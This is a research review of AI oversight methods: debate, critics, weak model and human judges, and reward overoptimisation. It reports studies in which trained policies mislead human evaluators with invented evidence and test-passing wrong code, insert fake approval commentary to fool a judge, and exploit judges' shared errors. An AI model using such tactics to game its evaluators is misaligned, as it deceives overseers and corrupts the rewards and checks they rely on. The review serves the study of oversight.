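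The debates did not cause many new rejections of correct solutions. Debate reduced the Opus judge's false positives compared with consultancy, but not compared with showing it only the solution. When it saw only the solution, the judge was too sceptical and rejected many correct ones. Adding the critic's opening made it accept 33 percentage points more of the correct solutions and 8.5 points more of the wrong ones.

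Rebuttals did not measurably change accuracy. In the three pairings that benefited from debate, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94–99% of the problems. With the smallest judge, Qwen3 4B, rebuttals turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but its macro-F1 did not improve. In the larger Qwen pairing, stopping after the critic's opening cost about 2.1 cents per problem, compared with 5.9 cents for a full debate. These results are for verdicts without training. When Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a weakened judge's verdicts, an extra turn helped.

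More text from the stronger model cannot explain the gains by itself. In a preliminary test on code, the researchers gave the judge two independent consultants, each defending its own solution. The larger Qwen judge did not do significantly better than with a single consultant, and the smallest judge did worse.

### What makes a critic useful

Elasky and colleagues propose a "usable advantage" as the explanation. This requires that the critic be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge check the critic's claims for itself.

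For the first part, they compared the critic's macro-F1 with that of the judge when it sees only the solution. The critic scored clearly higher in the three pairings that gained from debate. In the other two, the smallest Qwen judge scored within 0.7 points of its critic, and the gpt-oss judge scored slightly higher than its critic. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking work than producing it, so that ability alone is not enough for debate to help.

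For the second part, Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and recorded whether each judge had done its own checking, such as running through the program with a new input. The three judges that gained had done their own checking in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after a full debate. For gpt-oss, the share fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate, and for the smallest Qwen judge it fell from 67% to 53%. When a critic was present, these two judges tended to summarise what the critic had written.

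Two programming problems show the difference. In the first, a program had to build a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The program rejected s only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the larger Qwen judge tried the sample inputs and a trivial case, and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

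In the second problem, the program gave the wrong output for n = 0, and the gpt-oss critic named that input. The judge responded with a table in which the program handled n = 0 as a special case, although the code contains no such case. The judge then accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

The five pairings cannot show that both parts of the condition are necessary. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent in each pairing, so either one could account for the results. The researchers also derived the condition from the same pairings it explains. They suggest that developers measure both parts on a small labelled sample before relying on debate, which would test the condition again each time. Another weakness is that no human reviewed a sample of Claude's labels in the records of checking.

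The judges' own checking may also have contributed little. The judges that improved ended up within three points of the critic's macro-F1, as they would if they had copied its verdicts. Elasky and colleagues concede in the forum summary that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping", despite being told to verify the solution itself. On code, the larger Qwen judge had a recall (true positive rate) of 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Part of that drop may be due to harder problems, where a good critic makes most of its mistakes.

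### Gaps in solving ability

Three of the pairings are enough to show that the gap in unaided accuracy does not predict the gain:

| Debater / judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gap in percentage points | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 | 1.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 | 14.0 points |

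The Qwen and gpt-oss pairings worked on the same programming problems and had almost equal capability gaps, but only the Qwen pairing gained from debate. The Gemini pairing gained exactly as much as Qwen's, although its gap was about six times as wide. Gemini 3 Flash could rarely solve a grid puzzle, but it could often tell whether a rule it was given fit the examples.

In a more controlled test, the researchers kept the solutions and debates the same but replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model, which closed the gap in size. They also tried a simpler judge prompt, because the original contained elaborate instructions to distrust the author's defence and construct an independent check.

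| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Full debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

Within this range of capability gaps, accuracy with debate was about the same whichever judge was used. Debate helped the weaker judge more because that judge was less accurate without a critic.

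The prompt accounts for about half of the 14-point gain. Its sceptical instructions led the 35B judge to overrule correct solutions when no critic was present, which lowered the baseline. The researchers treat 7.3 points as the more robust estimate of the gain. However, the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every condition, partly because more of its replies were malformed. That judge gained nothing from debate with either prompt.

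The 35B judge scored 0.846 with the critic's opening, better than the 122B judge's 0.801 on the solution alone. But a 122B critic has to run first, so using the smaller judge does not necessarily save money. The critic's own verdicts have a macro-F1 of about 0.86, and a developer who trusts the critic could use them directly. The small judge is worth adding only if the developer does not trust the critic, and then it matters whether the judge can reject bad criticism.

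### A capability threshold

In their forum summary, Elasky and colleagues describe the result differently, saying that debate helps when the weak judge is above a "capabilities threshold". They place the three successful pairings above it. In an earlier version of the post, they explained that they had added a stronger summary, including the threshold, after feedback that the original undersold the paper.

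The scores do not support a simple threshold of judging skill above which debate helps. When the judges saw only a programming solution, gpt-oss 20B had a macro-F1 of 0.789, Qwen3 4B 0.729 and Qwen3.5 35B 0.661, yet debate helped only Qwen3.5 35B. These scores are not a clean ranking of the judges, because the solutions came from different models and the prompt hurt the 35B judge's performance. Still, gpt-oss 20B was clearly not a poor judge of code. Debate did not help it because it had no better critic to learn from and did little checking once a critic was present.

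The post later describes a subject-dependent threshold above which a judge verifies claims instead of summarising them. This version is closer to the usable-advantage condition, but it can't predict anything unless the threshold can be measured without first observing the judge in debates.

The post also reports results on competition mathematics, where the larger Qwen judge scored 0.535 after consultancy and 0.690 after debate, and the gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 and 0.746. Elasky and colleagues count both improvements as successes. But the gpt-oss judge had scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, so debate only reversed the drop caused by the consultant's defence. The paper leaves mathematics out of its main results. In pilot debates, critics sometimes approved a correct final number without checking the step on which it depended, and comparing answers with the key could not reveal the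 omission.

A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 could favour debate even if both judges guessed at random, as long as the consultancy judge accepted nearly everything. The researchers responded by calculating what random judges would score if they accepted solutions as often as the real judges did. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, random judges would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, so this bias explains about one point of debate's 14-point advantage. Debate raised balanced accuracy by 14.3 points in that pairing but raw accuracy by only 7.6, because most solutions were correct and debate mainly helped with the incorrect ones.

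### Asking the debaters to settle their disagreement

When a weak judge cannot decide between two expert arguments, the experts can try to resolve the disagreement themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure that draws on human mediation. Two models start with different answers. In each of up to five turns, they identify the premise or step on which their disagreement depends (the "crux"), and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The judge reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

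The questions came from three collections of very hard multiple-choice problems. The researchers kept the 620 on which exactly one of the two experts was right. One pair of experts was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The main judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants, without interaction | 57.0% |
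| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always following the better expert of each pair | 64.6% |

Debate seems to add almost 30 points to the judge's unaided accuracy. But since one of the two experts was always right, a judge that tossed a coin between their answers would score 50%. The uplift from debate is therefore about what a judge would get from seeing the two answers without any arguments. Disagreement resolution did better, but still scored slightly below a rule of always siding with Claude in the first pair and Kimi in the second. (Nobody would know in advance which expert to follow, of course, without some questions with known answers.)

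The judge had little to do in the new procedure. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then adopted their answer in 605 cases out of 607. Jiang and colleagues express the judge's accuracy approximately as

accuracy ≈ P(experts agree on the right answer) + P(experts still disagree) × q

where q is the judge's chance of choosing correctly between two remaining answers. With the second probability at 4% or less, even a perfect judge could hardly change the total. When the experts agree on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an "agreement trap", the judge almost always accepts it.

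To vary the judge's ability, they added GPT-4 as a judge for the first pair of experts and ranked the three judges on each set of questions by how well they did alone. On average, the weakest judges were 6.3 points more accurate with disagreement resolution than with debate, while the two stronger groups were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate with it. Disagreement resolution gives nearly the same answers with every judge, so the differences mostly reflect how well each judge handles a debate. The differences are small and come from one pair of experts and three sets of questions, so the pattern might not hold elsewhere.

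The procedure also assumes that the experts follow instructions and reason honestly. Jiang and colleagues argue that debate would be just as vulnerable to a dishonest model. That is doubtful when only one of the two models is dishonest, because in a debate the other always argues against it. In this procedure, an honest expert looking for agreement may be talked out of the right answer.

### Whether the results conflict

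Weak judges can benefit most from disagreement resolution even if judges below a threshold do not benefit from debate, because the two claims use different baselines. A judge too weak to follow a debate will do better under any procedure in which it does not have to decide, provided that the experts usually settle on the right answer.

The contrast between the weak results of Kenton and colleagues (2024) and the large gains in the critic experiments probably has more to do with the rules of the debates. In the 2024 study, one debater always had to argue for the wrong answer, so the judge could learn nothing from the fact that the debaters disagreed. When a critic is free to agree, its objection is evidence that the solution is wrong, even if the judge cannot follow the argument. The experts' agreement in disagreement resolution provides the same kind of evidence. Both procedures let a weak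 judge rely on a stronger model's opinion, which can raise accuracy a great deal without showing that the judge can tell a good argument from a bad one.

This difference matters for oversight because the judge is there to catch a strong model that is wrong or dishonest. The commenter on the forum post similarly wrote that the critic set-up sounds like "a scaffolded grader" and that researchers should test the adversarial case. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates are not adversarial and said they want to test both kinds under training.

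Faulty answer keys may explain some of the other disagreements. In preliminary experiments on a benchmark of Python tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that debate raised the judge's false positive rate to 90%, from 30% when the judge saw only the solution. They traced the increase to mismatches between the benchmark's task descriptions and its tests. An automated review flagged at least one problem in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

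Weaker judges tend to be less accurate when they have to decide between opposing arguments, but accuracy falls much less when they can adopt a capable critic's view. Uplift seems to be largest in a middle range of judge capability. In the Qwen experiment, it shrank as the judge caught up with the critic, while Gemma 7B and Qwen3 4B were too weak to gain anything. The toy verifiers of Hammond and Adam-Day showed a similar pattern. The evidence for the two ends of this range comes from different models and tasks, so no single experiment has yet covered the whole range.

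There is less evidence about a fixed judge facing ever stronger debaters, the situation a human overseer would face. The flat debater ratings in Engels and colleagues and the small effect of debater strength in the 2024 study suggest that the judge would stay about as accurate. But those debaters, like those in Khan and colleagues' main experiments, were ordinary assistants, and training them to be honest may have made them worse at defending wrong answers.

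## Human judges compared with weaker model judges

Researchers often use a small model as a judge to learn how a person would judge. This saves a lot of work. One study, described below, took 45 human evaluators a total of 150 hours.

Using a weaker model in place of a human judge relies on an assumption that has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that a procedure that makes a model judge more accurate also makes people more accurate. That would be enough for choosing between debate and consultancy, and earlier experiments give it some support. Debate beat consultancy for both people and models when the judge could not see the story, and training against a small verifier made solutions easier for hurried contractors to judge. The strong version is that people and models also make the same mistakes, which matters because a policy learns to exploit its judge's errors.

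Even the weak version is open to doubt. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgement, conflicting values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise. A small model also lacks expertise, but it does not get bored, and its biases may differ from a person's.

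### One hundred claims about science and technology

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared people and models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten areas such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and black holes. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false statement is that the country funded exploratory research and gave up on the idea as not viable. Each false statement fits a broader false belief, in this case that nobody has managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft.

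Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. There was no hidden source text. Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then read the debate and answered again. The first answer shows what the judge knew beforehand, so the experiment needs no separate group answering without the debate.

The researchers kept responses from 507 people, who were recruited online and told not to look anything up. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy. Eight models gave more than 75,000 verdicts. The table shows the results for people and for models that were not told what to believe.

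| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

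Consultancy did not help the human judges. Their accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that judged consultancies, fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

### People who started below chance

Before reading a debate, the 92 people who read one were right less often than chance. This was partly because the researchers deliberately made the false statements plausible and balanced the sample so that about half of the participants held the false general belief. Participants with that belief were right only 20% of the time beforehand.

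The low starting score was also partly bad luck. Two other groups, who would later discuss the debate with other judges, went through the same first steps and started at 50–52%. An unusually low score that comes from guessing tends to rise the next time people answer, whatever they read in between. The final score of 57.6% also has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so on its own it is not clearly better than chance. It is also not clearly better than the consultancy group's 48.75%, since the standard error of that difference is nearly 8 points.

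Combining all three groups that read a debate, and using the answers they gave before any discussion, gives a more reliable estimate. Of these 324 people, 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% afterwards. Fifty-eight switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it. If the debates had only made people change their answers at random, about equal numbers would have switched in each direction. People therefore seem to learn from these debates, but the gain is probably closer to 10 points than to 16.

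### Models that already knew the answers

Carro and colleagues chose judges that rank below Claude Opus 4.5 on general benchmarks, and they use that rank to measure the capability gap. They consider the gap largest for people and small open models. But on the task itself, even Gemma 3 4B was right 72.3% of the time before reading anything, more often than people were after a debate. The facts were probably in the models' training data.

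The "weaker AI models" in the paper's title are thus weaker than the debaters but more accurate on these questions than the unaided human judges. People had the lowest unaided accuracy of any judges in the study, and they benefited from debate, so the results do not show that debate fails when the judge is weak. In Kenton and colleagues (2026), for instance, the weakened judge gained more from an extra turn of debate than the standard judge did.

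The high starting scores also leave little room for improvement. GPT-5.2 gained only 5.6 points, but that removed more than a third of its errors, while the 16-point gain among people removed a little over a quarter of theirs.

Much of Gemma's loss of almost 25 points has another cause, the order of the arguments. Every debate appeared in both orders. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama's figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Other small judges have the same weakness. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model changed its verdict in 32% of cases when two answers swapped places, compared with 12–15% for the stronger MiniMax models. An experimenter can detect this bias by running each debate in both orders. Even without the bias, the debates would not have helped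 Gemma, which did slightly worse in its better order than it had unaided.

Even with these objections, the evidence still shows that debate harmed Gemma's judging and moderately helped people. It doesn't support the broader claim that debate suits human judges better than model judges, because the two groups started with such different levels of knowledge. Using a model to represent a person is still a serious problem, because the same debates changed the models' accuracy by anything from −25 to +6 points, and the result would therefore depend on which model the researcher chose.

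### Beliefs assigned by a prompt

To lower the models' starting accuracy to a human level, the researchers instructed them to hold the true general belief half of the time and the false one the other half. The models' average accuracy before the debate then fell to around 50%, at least for the larger ones.

| Judge with the false general belief | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
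| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

People appear much more willing than the models to change their minds, but the models were playing assigned roles rather than stating their own beliefs. A participant who thinks that scientists have never made mirror-image molecules may not have heard of them, and can learn about them from the debate. A model playing a sceptic probably knows the facts already. Its prompt contained instructions to answer from the assigned point of view and also to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may conflict. GPT-5.2's drop to 5.6% could therefore show that it stayed in character, not that the debate misled it.

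The researchers also tried to push the small open models towards a persona, such as an astronomer or someone afraid of flying, by altering the models' internal activity. Used alone, this barely instilled the false belief in Llama and Qwen. In Gemma it also damaged correct knowledge.

The assigned beliefs also made the models' confidence a poor guide to their accuracy. For human judges, keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. Models assigned a false belief were more confident when they were wrong, because their confidence followed the instructions. A developer could not safely use that confidence to decide which cases to send to a better judge.

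### Panels of judges

A panel can correct its members' errors if the members make different ones. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took each group's majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and to 65.3% when the votes of more confident members counted more. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

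Voting did not significantly improve accuracy for panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion helped only in panels of seven that mixed different models, where accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different demographic personas, so it's unclear whether the mix of models or the mix of personas mattered.

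Identical models are poor jurors because their errors coincide. If the errors of n judges have a correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimates ρ at 0.94–0.97 for panels of Qwen3 models on one benchmark. With ρ at 0.95, seven judges are worth 1.04. For MiniMax panels ρ was about 0.7, which makes seven judges worth 1.3. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent either.

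*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar overlap in errors between different kinds of model. Jev, a model built for making such decisions, was confidently wrong in 83 cases, and in 82 of those the median verdict of three large language models was the same wrong answer. Some of these apparent errors may be due to faulty labels, which would exaggerate the overlap, but no panel in the comparison significantly outperformed its best single member.

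Errors that judges share are especially dangerous in debate because a dishonest debater can target them. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), which shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. It proposes diverse juries as a possible remedy but warns that a majority vote preserves any error that most jurors share. The panel results are consistent with that warning. They are weak evidence on the remedy, because the debaters argued for statements that the researchers had written in advance, whereas a dishonest debater with a free choice would look for the false claim that the whole jury was most likely to accept.

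### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested the strong version of the assumption by comparing individual verdicts. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that home-made cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants and could cite reference sources. The judge could question them over three rounds.

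| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Consultancy did badly because a single consultant was so persuasive, whereas in debates someone always defended the right answer. When a judge had the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge gave it up about half of the time. Mainstream judges gave it up 60% of the time.

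Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points for mainstream judges and about 5 for sceptics, but a test for a difference between the groups was inconclusive (p = 0.13). The two groups also started with nearly the same accuracy, so general scepticism about the pandemic did not make people much worse at judging these particular claims. In Carro and colleagues' study, by contrast, people with the true general belief started about 40 points ahead of those with the false one. The pandemic study is therefore a weaker test of whether debate can correct a mistaken belief than its recruitment of sceptics suggests.

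Rahman and colleagues found that model judges were about as accurate as people after a debate but often reached different verdicts. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B 70.7%, compared with 70.1% for people. When models judged the same debates as people, the model and the person agreed on only 67.9% of verdicts. Two judges with these accuracies would agree on 58% if their errors were unrelated. The agreement rate implies that when a person was wrong, the model was also wrong a little under half of the time. Two people would not agree perfectly either, so the target should be lower than 100%, but the models and people clearly made many different mistakes despite their similar accuracy. In consultancies, they agreed on 52.2% of verdicts, about what two coin tosses would give.

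The researchers then gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and pandemic beliefs of individual participants. Its agreement with them rose to 64.7% in consultancies but fell to 66.1% in debates. Its accuracy in debates rose to 78.5% when the debaters knew the judge's profile and 77.3% when they did not. Rahman and colleagues present this approach as a promising way to supervise AI systems, and it may be. But the profiles did not make GPT-4o better at imitating human judges in debates, because they made it more accurate than the participants without bringing its verdicts closer to theirs.

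People and small models both tend to accept wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), about 60–65% of the errors of the three best small judges were acceptances of a wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues found that such acceptances made up at least 70% of errors in 14 of 20 combinations of models and procedures, even though most of the programs their judges saw were correct. People and models may still accept different wrong answers.

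### People judging a model trained on a stand-in

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how well people judge a policy trained for human approval. As is usual in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a cheaper substitute for human graders supplied the reward during training, and people judged the results only at the end.

The first task was to answer two-choice questions about long stories and argue for the answer. The researchers trained one policy with a reward model that imitated human verdicts on such arguments, and another with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For the second task, programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study they noticed that evaluators mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the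 two simplest tests in the benchmark.

The human judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had the story and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Human error rate, before → after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
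|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. With the first reward model, readers did worse than a coin toss on questions with two options. Error rates rose for 71–90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people did not cause the effect. Carelessness did not cause it either, because the readers used their full three minutes and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

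Training changed the model's answers in ways that defeated the evaluators' usual checks. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and readers noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were also more tangled, so evaluators relied more on testing them. Those programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one.

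The substitute for human programmers agreed with a human evaluator almost as well as two human evaluators agreed with each other, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63. The policy still exploited it, and the exploits also worked on people who had played no part in the training. So the strong version of the assumption can hold well enough to do harm. However, these rewards came from human verdicts or copied human habits. An ordinary small model used as a judge is less likely to share people's blind spots, so a policy that learns to fool it might produce answers that a person would reject at once.

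Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the correct answers instead of a substitute for human approval. Those policies became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often.

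## Judges used as the training reward

In experiments by Wen and colleagues, evaluators used much the same checks before and after the policy was trained, but the checks worked far less well afterwards. Model judges are also usually less accurate on answers from a policy trained to maximize their scores than on ordinary answers. Most published accuracy figures are for ordinary answers, but a developer who uses a judge as the reward depends on its accuracy on the trained policy's answers.

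Training a policy on a judge's scores changes which mistakes reach the judge. Suppose a judge rejects 95% of a policy's wrong answers, and most of the 5% it accepts cite a real theorem that doesn't apply. This weakness hardly matters on ordinary answers. But in training, wrong answers that cite a theorem earn a reward and other wrong answers earn nothing, so the policy writes more of the first kind. Once most of its mistakes are of this kind, the judge accepts most of its mistakes, even though the judge hasn't changed. Raising the score a judge gives by exploiting its errors, instead of by being right, is called judge hacking.

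A weakness in the judge does harm only if the policy finds it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tried to predict, before training, which weaknesses a policy would exploit. Its measure, exposure, depends on how often the judge accepts a given kind of wrong answer and how likely the policy is to write it. Exposure predicted the exploits better than the judge's ordinary accuracy, with an AUC 0.595 higher. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so ordinary accuracy scored at most 0.405, which is no better than guessing. The comparison rests on only 14 cases in which a policy took up an exploit. In one control run, the policy wrote the relevant kind of answer just 5 times in 76,800 samples and never learned to use it.

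### Early measurements with reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect. Human grading would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. When they optimised a policy against each small model, that model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

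The researchers fitted curves to the gold score R as a function of d, the distance the policy had moved from its starting point. d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They optimised using both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning.

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and β how fast the small model's errors reduce that gain. In best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β, so halving β doubles both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs. In reinforcement learning, the peak occurs at d = e^(α/β − 1). There, α hardly depended on the size of the reward model, and larger reward models helped by lowering β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000,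 and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Random errors alone would not normally make the gold score fall. If the small model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score would still rise, by about half as much as the small model's score. The fall suggests that the small models also had systematic errors, which the policy learned to exploit.

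Reward models trained on more data were harder to exploit, but Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

More surprisingly, a policy 500 times the size of its reward model exploited it no more than a policy 100 times its size. Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a reward model of 12 million. The larger policy gained less because it was better to begin with, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also almost the same. The comparison covers only two policies, both GPT-3 models that would have been much worse than current models at working out what a grader rewards.

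### The capability gap or the judge

Wang used modern language-model judges to study the same question, whether judge hacking depends on the capability gap between the policy and the judge or mainly on how good the judge is. The experiments covered 12 pairings of policy and judge on school mathematics. The table shows the results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. Each judge started with a threshold that accepted 80% of correct answers.

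| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before → late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% |

Hacking was less deep against better judges. Across all 12 pairings, its depth correlated at −0.69 with the judge's AUC, but only at −0.30 with the gap between the judge's skill at judging and the policy's skill at solving. A judge's size was a rough guide within a model family but a poor one across families, as the two 7-billion-parameter judges show.

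Two comparisons that Wang specified in advance are also evidence against the gap between judge and policy as the explanation. In one, a 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over its policy than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over a stronger policy, but the smaller judge began accepting a large share of new wrong answers about 3.5 times sooner. With only 12 pairings, however, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the policy, so the experiment provides little evidence about much weaker judges.

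No pairing raised the policy's average accuracy on unseen problems by more than 4 percentage points. The judge was not always the reason, since the 0.5-billion-parameter policy had no detectable gain even when Wang based the reward on the answer key instead. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points with that reward.

The undetected mistakes were ordinary. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the policy gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

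### Training against a judge, with and without a critic

If a fixed judge has weaknesses that training will find, a critic might point them out as they appear. Kenton and colleagues (2026) tested this at a larger scale. Their policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen throughout. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The researchers compared three procedures:

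- A: the policy writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- AB: the policy also plays a critic, which argues against the solution before the judge decides.
- ABA: the solver replies to the critic before the judge decides.

The judge votes eight times. The solver's reward is the share of votes it receives, r, and the critic's is 1 − r. Solver and critic share one set of weights and train at the same time. At deployment, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer from the debate.

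Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC steadily fell. Accuracy on unseen problems peaked early and then declined. The solver had learned to use an authoritative tone, skip steps, and add commentary written as if the judge or an opponent had already approved the solution. That commentary appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights never changed, so the solver's writing must have caused this.

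One of the accepted solutions shows how a judge can follow an argument closely and still miss the error. A boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always be typed next, so it counted only the possible sets of letters remaining from 1 to 7 and got 2⁷ = 128. But letter 9 may already have been typed, or may arrive after some of the remaining letters have been typed. With k earlier letters remaining, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is 704. The judge repeated the solver's reasoning step by step, including the assumption, and called it sound.

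With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. In one debate late in training, the solver minimised an expression by using a value at the edge of the permitted range. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that no set of positive numbers reaches that value. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed.

Debate also raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap to the peak reached with the answer key. That share would fall to 23% if debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, and the other two peaks stayed the same. The peak with the answer key comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted several answers to the same problem as independent.

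The stability matters more than the peak accuracy. The researchers used the answer key to find each peak, and a developer without one would not know when to stop training. Comparing the peaks therefore favors the baseline, because a developer would probably have kept training it after its accuracy began to fall.

Two simpler remedies made matters worse. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking, apparently because it chose based on something other than correctness. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered peak performance, and the decline that followed was steeper.

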